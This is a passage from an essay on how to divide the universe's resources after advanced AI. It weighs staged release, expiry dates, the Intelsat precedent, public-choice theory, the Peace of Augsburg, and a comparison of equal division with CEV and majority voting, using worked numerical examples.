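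The longer people wait to hand out galaxies, the more of them move out of reach. Toby Ord has estimated that about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe is lost each year, which is about 4 of the 20 billion galaxies. Waiting a century would lose about 400 galaxies and waiting a millennium about 4,000, which seems a small loss for a better decision. But if each wait is ten times as long as the last, the tenth release comes after 10 billion years, when most of the remaining galaxies will be out of reach. Night-watchmen could prevent this by traveling to the reserved galaxies early and holding them in trust.

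The voting rule matters even more with staged release. Suppose the first round distributes 10 percent of all the resources, and Rosa owns 55 percent of that. She has only 5.5 percent of the total, but if later votes go by share, she can decide who gets the remaining 90 percent. Voting by head would give people born since the first round a meaningful say, as long as holders hadn't filled the electorate with their followers. The critic also noted that people might use their first shares to make themselves more capable, so a later contest would need adjusting to stay fair.

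### Expiry dates and Intelsat

Another way to keep rules from lasting forever is to set an end date. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people reauthorize them, perhaps after 20 years. It cites a letter in which Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth "belongs always to the living generation". Jefferson took the number from mortality tables, which showed that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years. His argument is less useful to people who expect to live for a billion years, since the generation that signed the agreement might never die.

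The essay also suggests measuring the period in "subjective" time, so that a law would end after a set amount of computation. This would suit software minds that think a thousand times faster than people and experience 20,000 years in 20 calendar years. But it would let anyone with enough computers bring the end date closer by doing more computation.

An end date also brings back the choice of baseline, because people must decide what happens if they can't agree on a replacement. If the rule against seizing galaxies lapsed without agreement, the holders with the strongest forces could refuse to renew it and take what they wanted. If the old rule stayed in force until people replaced it, whoever benefited from it could drag out the talks.

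Intelsat, the satellite consortium that protested about Tonga's orbital positions, handled rule changes well. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States wanted a quick agreement in 1964, so it accepted interim terms and promised to negotiate definitive ones later. The interim terms favored the United States by tying votes to how much each country used the system. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and under those terms its share could not fall below 50.5 percent.

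The United States still couldn't make important decisions alone. These needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so at least some European countries had to agree. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so Europe could delay such a decision but couldn't block it forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

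Negotiations on the definitive agreements began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent regardless of usage. They also phased out COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, as manager by 1979. Intelsat now had one body in which each country had one vote and another in which votes depended on usage, which was something like a share.

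*How to Make the Future Better* says that the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. The United States then gave up its majority, as it had expected to. It had reasons to cooperate, since it wanted a worldwide system to win influence during the Cold War and needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. A country that controlled a superintelligence under an interim agreement might need nothing from the others by the time talks on new terms began. A night-watchman could make it attend the talks, but if the interim terms stayed in force until everyone agreed to new ones, the country could keep its majority by never agreeing.

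## Does division leave fewer contested choices, or only hide them?

Under a division scheme, people argue over five founding choices so that they can leave each other alone afterwards. This is worthwhile only if it prevents a lot of later argument and if people are more likely to agree about the founding choices than about how to live.

### The costs of deciding together

*The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) distinguishes two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses a person expects from other people's actions that she can't control. Decision-making costs are the time and effort it takes her to reach agreement with others. Wearing red underwear causes neither, since nobody else is worse off and nobody else has to agree. Division is attractive because it makes many choices more like this one. If Ann and Ben live in different galaxies, her religion does him almost no harm,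 so they have no reason to vote on it.

When a group must decide together, both costs depend on how many members have to agree. The book's chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes a hypothetical town that pays for its roads from a property tax and lets anyone order repairs to their own street. Each resident gets most of the benefit and pays only a small part of the bill, so the town repairs too many streets. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because nobody consents to their own loss. But decision-making costs rise, steeply so near unanimity. Any member can then hold out for most of the gains, because the others need that member's consent and can't turn to someone else, as they could under majority rule.

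A rational person would choose the rule with the lowest total cost. Suppose ten groups share a universe. This table lists invented numbers for one group's external costs, followed by its decision-making costs.

| Groups that must agree | Ordinary question | Question that could cost a group its property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 + 1 = 91 | 144 + 1 = 145 |
| 5 | 50 + 25 = 75 | 80 + 25 = 105 |
| 8 | 20 + 64 = 84 | 32 + 64 = 96 |
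| 10 | 0 + 100 = 100 | 0 + 100 = 100 |

For the ordinary question, the best rule requires five groups to agree, and each group loses 75 under it. If each group would lose less than that by letting the others do as they like, it should prefer to leave the question to the holders. Supporters of division expect this to be true of most questions once people live far apart. When property is at risk, the best rule requires eight groups to agree. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expect people to insist on something close to unanimity before anyone can change their property rights. The founding choices also put property at risk, so division reduces the number of joint decisions but keeps the hardest ones.

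Having fewer decisions to make isn't a merit in itself. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock observe that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision-making costs mattered. *The Rule of Unanimity* argues that if these costs were negligible, a rational person would always want unanimous consent. AI advisers who could negotiate a treaty in seconds would reduce the need for division if they made unanimity practical. They might not, because much of the decision-making cost near unanimity comes from people holding out for better terms, and a skilled adviser might be very good at that.

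### Do people agree more easily on rules?

Buchanan and Tullock think people can agree on a rule more easily than on the disputes it will later settle, because when they choose the rule they don't know which side of those disputes they will be on. They are like players discussing the rules of a game before it starts. To back a rule that favors her own group, a person must be able to predict which issues will come up and how each rule would decide them. She must also expect to gain more on those issues than she loses on all the others, and everyone else must accept her rule. Buchanan and Tullock think people can often make the predictions but will rarely meet the other conditions.

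Rosa, who owns 55 percent of all wealth, shows how much uncertainty this requires. Suppose her utility is the square root of the number of galaxies she gets. Under the wealth rule, she gets 55 galaxies if she is the richest person, worth about 7.4 to her, and 5 if she is not, worth about 2.2. Under the equal rule, she gets 10, worth about 3.2. She prefers the equal rule only if she thinks her chance of still being the richest on the day of the division is below 18 percent. She might believe that if the division is a century away, but she is unlikely to if it is next year.

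Buchanan and Tullock admit that their theory has little relevance to a society sharply split into classes or religious groups that form predictable coalitions, if one coalition starts with a clear advantage. They add that some movement between groups is enough to restore the uncertainty their theory depends on. They also assume that people choose the first rule unanimously.

The argument is fairly convincing for some founding choices, such as whether to measure galaxies by mass or by usable energy, because nobody knows yet which would leave them better off. It is less convincing when people can already predict how a choice would affect them. A shareholder in an AI company knows what a baseline of present property would do for her, and a chicken farmer can guess what would happen if chickens became claimants.

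### A sure tenth or a chance of everything

The defender of *AI 2040* who praised religious toleration added that people who refuse to live and let live are betting that whoever wins the struggle will do better than liberalism would.

Suppose ten groups could either fight over 100 galaxies or take 10 each. Each group has an equal chance of winning the fight, which destroys nothing, and the losers get nothing.

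| Utility of n galaxies | Sure share of 10 | One-in-ten chance of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| √n | 3.16 | 1 |
| n | 10 | 10 |
| n² | 100 | 1,000 |

More generally, if the utility of n galaxies is n raised to the power a, the sure share is worth

10^(1 − a)

times as much as the gamble. Division therefore wins when a is less than 1, so that each additional galaxy matters less than the last. This is probably true of anyone who wants a long and comfortable life. It isn't true of someone who wants to create as much happiness as possible and would find the thousandth galaxy as useful as the first.

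Even that person has a reason to prefer division if fighting is destructive. If a fight would ruin 30 of the galaxies, the gamble is worth only 7 to her. But if she believes she has a one-in-five chance of winning, the gamble is worth 14, and she may choose to fight.

The calculation also changes when people care about what others do with their shares. Suppose one of the ten groups is cruel. Division gives it 10 galaxies for certain, while a fight gives it a one-in-ten chance of getting all 100. The expected number of galaxies under its control is 10 either way, so someone who minds each one equally would have no preference, but someone who wants no cruelty anywhere would prefer the fight, which has a 90 percent chance of preventing it.

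Arbital reports a related objection by Thomas Cederborg to one way of negotiating over an AI's goals, in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1 percent of people would use that power to make a hell for everyone else, and such a hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For an ordinary person, the outcome if talks fail is worth at best

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

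which is slightly worse than nothing. The malicious 1 percent could then demand control of everything in return for not doing harm. Equal shares would limit them to 1 percent of the resources and keep their present enemies out of reach. But if they fill their share with new victims, and other people care about those victims as much as about anyone else, the sum is still −0.01. It improves only if the common rules forbid such hells, so the case for division depends heavily on the enforcement rules.

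### The religious peace of 1555

Europe's history of religious toleration gives some support to both claims about division. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 was a kind of division scheme that let most rulers in the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. People who disagreed with their ruler could sell their property and move.

After the Peace of Augsburg, rulers no longer had to agree about the Mass, but they still had to decide the terms of the division. The treaty recognized only Catholicism and Lutheranism, so Calvinists had no protection. It let Protestant princes keep church lands taken before 1552, which left the parties to quarrel over lands that changed hands later. They also disputed whether a Catholic bishop who became a Protestant could keep his territory.

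These quarrels helped cause the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618 and killed millions of people, although religion was not its only cause. The Peace of Westphalia ended the war in 1648, extended the settlement to Calvinists, and generally restored church property to whichever side had held it at the start of 1624. In terms of a division scheme, the parties corrected the list of claimants and chose a new baseline. Living and letting live did work better than fighting, but it took nearly a century and a war to settle who was included and which date to use as the baseline.

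### Conflict over the rules

Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, gives a reason to expect quarrels over rules. Reviewing a generation of research on voting, he concluded that people's tastes rarely, if ever, produce a stable outcome by themselves. He therefore wanted political scientists to study institutions, which he called "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". If a rule is a taste that has hardened for a while, people who dislike its results have a reason to attack the rule.

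In Riker's view of politics, losers may lose their property, their freedom or even their lives, so they have strong reasons to upset a settlement. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) describes how they might do it. They can change who takes part, which options are available, how people think about the options, or how the group decides, or they can move the decision somewhere else. People could do all of this before a division of the universe. For example, Carl could make copies of himself, and a government that expects to lose a worldwide vote could insist on a treaty between states.

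Fiorina and Shepsle think scholars have exaggerated the difference between stable and unstable outcomes, and they doubt that economics differs much from politics in this respect. In a market, though, people who dislike the terms can usually refuse to trade. Division gives holders the same freedom to refuse in their later dealings, but nobody can refuse the founding choices and still have a secure share.

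Riker's argument and Buchanan and Tullock's seem to conflict, but which of them applies depends on how well people can predict what a rule will do. Suppose ten later disputes are each worth one galaxy to Ann, and two possible rules would decide every one of them in opposite ways. If she guesses correctly with probability q how a rule would decide each dispute, backing the rule that looks better to her gains her on average

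10 × (2q − 1)

galaxies compared with backing the other. If she is only guessing, q is 0.5 and the gain is zero, so she has no selfish reason to fight over the rule. If q is 0.6, the gain is 2 galaxies, and if she can predict everything, it is 10, as much as all the disputes together.

A superintelligent adviser would bring q closer to 1, removing the uncertainty that Buchanan and Tullock count on. The parties might therefore do better to choose their rules before asking their AIs how those rules would affect them. But then they also wouldn't find out beforehand if a rule would have terrible consequences for everybody.

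### Is there a private sphere to protect?

In *The Myth of Ownership*, Murphy and Nagel (2002) argue against the idea that people own things first and make collective decisions afterwards. Debates about fair taxes usually start from what people earn before tax and ask how much the state may take. According to *The Myth of Pretax Income*, a review of the book, Murphy and Nagel reply that income before tax means income in a world without taxes. Such a world would have no government, and in the resulting anarchy nobody would have an income. People can therefore be entitled only to what a legitimate system leaves them after tax.

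Hale argued similarly that property law shapes everyone's bargaining power. The point applies even more clearly to a galaxy that Ann has never visited and could not hold without a night-watchman. If the night-watchman keeps 1 percent of every share to fund its work, it isn't taking something she already owned. On this view, the common rules create the property, so it makes no sense to say that division leaves people's property alone while aggregation interferes with it.

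*On The Right to Private Property and Entitlement to One's Income* agrees that people have no right to their pretax income but rejects this argument for it, because the conclusion doesn't depend on whether property is a natural right. The paper argues instead that people have a right to the fruits of their labor, but that nobody can say what those fruits are without norms of fair bargaining and pricing. Even that right would give Ann no claim to a galaxy where nobody has worked.

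Even if these arguments are right, some collective rules are less intrusive than others. Ann can pray undisturbed only because a common rule keeps intruders out of her house, but nobody has to vote on her prayers. A supporter of division can accept that people make property rights together and still prefer to set them once, in broad terms, instead of deciding together how everyone should live.

The arguments expose a gap in the case based on decision costs. Buchanan and Tullock deliberately "jump over" the first collective step, in which people define rights and arrange to enforce them. They think this step clearly benefits everyone, and that without it we don't know what individuals we are discussing. Block and DiLorenzo, in *Constitutional Economics*, object that a rational theory can't skip it. Skipping it is at least convenient for an ordinary constitution, since most land already has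 owners, but in a division of the universe that step includes most of what the parties are negotiating about. Buchanan and Tullock's analysis therefore explains why life after the division might be peaceful, but explains much less about how to reach the division. They also say that property rights "can never be defined once and for all", so the parties may have to return to the first step.

### Passing the buck

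Another complaint is that division hands the difficult decisions to somebody else. In the forum discussion about giving everyone a share, one participant argued that instead of deciding what to do with the universe, people would have to decide how to improve many humans until they could be trusted to choose well. The participant also said that some people dislike responsibility. The reply was that holders could rent out their computing power until they had a use for it, and that keeping control of the future means deciding what happens in the end.

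Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same temptation among AI designers. They can have a system follow society's views, hoping to make it ethical without thinking about ethics themselves. Baum argues that this doesn't work because society has no single view. Different methods of combining people's views give different results, and the designers choose which method to use.

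A forum proposal for private utopias illustrates his point. An AI would build a separate utopia for each living person, as isolated from the others as that person wished. Nobody could simulate another existing person without that person's consent. The AI would set the common rules by striking a bargain on everyone's behalf, with everyone's death as the outcome if there is no agreement.

A reader of the proposal asked why the bargain would protect a hated person if a large group wanted to simulate and punish him, and only he and a few others objected. The author acknowledged that under Nash's rule, such a person might get something better than death but worse than a private utopia. The author thought he would be better protected by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a formula that is meant to give everyone the same fraction of the largest gain they could hope for. His safety in a world of private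 utopias could therefore depend on a choice between two formulas that most of its residents have never heard of.

### Should moral questions come first?

Some people worry less about who gets a share of the resources than about what everyone will do with theirs. One participant in the discussion of private utopias feared that most of these utopias would create very little value for the resources they used.

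Suppose Ann believes that her plan would produce 100 units of value per galaxy and that everybody else's would produce 1. If ten groups hold 10 galaxies each, she expects

10 × 100 + 90 × 1 = 1,090

units out of a possible 10,000. By her standards, division wastes 89 percent of the universe. A fight with equal odds is no better, because a one-in-ten chance of 10,000 units and a nine-in-ten chance of 100 also average 1,090. Trade might help, since people who care mainly about life near Earth could sell her distant galaxies cheaply. But she would gain much more if the others came to agree with her. If there were a one-in-five chance that a serious inquiry would persuade everyone, and otherwise they divided the galaxies as before, holding the inquiry first would raise her expected total to 2,872.

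The reader who asked why the delegates in *AI 2040* don't resolve moral philosophy before they negotiate argued more generally that if the scenario's AIs can work out exactly what a ban on torture should cover, they could probably answer most other important questions in philosophy with a little more time. The project member who replied agreed in principle. He hoped that people would make progress on making AIs good enough at philosophy during the scenario's many years with AIs of roughly human ability.

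Waiting a century would mean losing very few galaxies. The greater danger is that the truce might not last. If there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that somebody breaks it and seizes control, the chance over a century is about 9.5 percent. A group whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources might reasonably take its tenth of the resources now, unless it can secure the truce first.

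People might also refuse to accept the answer. Another participant in the *AI 2040* discussion said they hadn't brought up CEV as an alternative because they wanted a plan that a fairly smart person could read in one paragraph and recognize as fair, and they didn't yet have that paragraph for CEV. "Everyone gets an equal share" is much easier to explain, though it leaves out most of the founding choices.

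Consulting AIs first doesn't remove those choices either. Baum argues that designers can't leave the AI to figure out whose views to include, because how it approaches the question depends on how they designed it. His example is women's suffrage, which in the United States and other countries began with men voting to extend the vote. An AI that answers moral questions by consulting people needs a list of whom to consult. Otherwise, its designers have to choose another method.

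The case for holding an inquiry before the division seems strongest for questions that the treaty must settle for everyone, such as whether software can suffer or whether animals are claimants. A mistake on these questions could harm beings who have no share to protect themselves with. People can investigate the best use of a galaxy after the division, each within their own share, and change their plans if they learn something.

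### Division, CEV and majority vote compared

Baum says that anyone who wants an AI to act on a group's views must answer three questions: who counts (standing), how to find out what they value (measurement), and how to combine the results (aggregation). Anyone designing a division scheme must answer them too, although a simple equal split requires measuring only resources, not what people want. The table adds two questions about what happens after the division.

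| Decision | Division | CEV | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who counts? | Who gets a share, and whether copies, animals and AIs do | Whose wishes the AI extrapolates | Who may vote |
| What is measured, and how? | What counts as a resource, in what units, and perhaps what people want | What it means for someone to know more or think longer | Which options are on the ballot |
| How are the results combined? | Baseline and division rule, including sales | Weights, a common scale, and what to do when wishes conflict | The threshold, and the order of votes |
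| What limits the result? | Enforcement rules | Whether anyone can check or reject it | Rights that a majority can't remove |
| How can it change? | Amendment rule | Whether the AI repeats the procedure | Who may call another vote |

Division, voting and CEV all need an answer in every row, so division has no advantage in the number of founding choices. After the founding, it leaves people fewer joint decisions than voting does, because voters have to decide each new question together and holders don't. But CEV also leaves few, since the AI acts on people's extrapolated wishes without asking them to agree again.

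A mistake about who counts is also harder to correct under division than under CEV. Arbital argues for leaving mammals off the list of those whose wishes CEV extrapolates, because the AI will protect animals anyway if people would care about them on reflection. Including animals could make a mistake permanent. Under division, people who care about animals could protect them only in their own shares, unless they persuaded or paid the other holders. Baum makes a related point about future generations, who could vastly outnumber people alive now. He warns that giving standing only to the present generation could lead to extreme injustice, and thinks the question of who has standing can matter more than whether an AI follows society's views.

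One advantage of division is that anyone can check whether they received as much as their neighbor, once people have agreed on a measure. CEV's most important choices, by contrast, could be buried in its procedure. For example, Arbital describes a safeguard against a majority with terrible wishes. The AI also extrapolates the wishes of the people who helped with the project, weighted by their contributions, and checks whether they would reject the result for humanity as a whole. If they would, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors' extrapolated wishes reject that result too, the AI shuts down safely. This may be a sensible precaution, but it gives the builders a veto that a phrase like "what humanity would want" doesn't suggest.

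Division also involves choices that are harder to see, especially the choice of baseline, because leaving present owners in place can look like making no choice. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment approaches often combine people's values only implicitly or indirectly. A rule that everyone can see may also tempt people to manipulate it. Seth Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could change what society values by changing who belongs to it, through fertility policy or even genocide. Under equal division, anyone who halved the number of other claimants beforehand would nearly double their own share.

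People also disagree about the founding choices, perhaps as strongly as about anything else. A comment on Arbital's article describes five imaginary people with rival views about whose wishes an AI should follow. One would count every living person equally, and a second would count every creature whose wishes the AI could plausibly extrapolate. A third would weight people by their present influence, and a fourth would count everyone who has ever lived. The fifth, who has many children, would count future generations. According to the comment, probably none of these options stands out enough to end the argument. It adds that if someone became dictator of the world tomorrow, people could justifiably object whether the dictator redistributed everything equally or left things as they are.

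To see whether division reduces disagreement overall, suppose that ten groups face three questions. The numbers of groups that object are again invented.

| Question | If there is one answer for all | If each holder decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which religion should people practice? | 9 object | 2 object |
| Should people live in cities, forests or simulations? | 7 object | 0 object |
| May people farm animals? | 4 object to a ban | 6 object to allowing it |
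| Total | 20 | 8 |

Two groups can't tolerate false religion anywhere, so they object even if nobody interferes with their own religion. Letting each holder decide whether to allow animal farming creates more objections than banning it, because the six groups that oppose farming care about animals in every share. Still, division reduces the total number of objections from 20 to 8, which supports the claim that it removes conflict rather than just hiding it.

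But the result depends on how much weight each objection gets. If an objection about animals counts ten times as much as any other, a single answer for everyone scores 9 + 7 + 40 = 56, and letting holders decide scores 2 + 0 + 60 = 62, so division does slightly worse. A mixed scheme that bans farming everywhere and leaves the other two questions to holders scores 42, better than either. Choosing it requires someone to judge that the six groups' concern for animals outweighs the four groups' wish to farm them, which means putting different people's objections on a common scale.

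Division neither removes nor hides some disputes. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Neither side would accept a galaxy with a perfect replica of the site instead.
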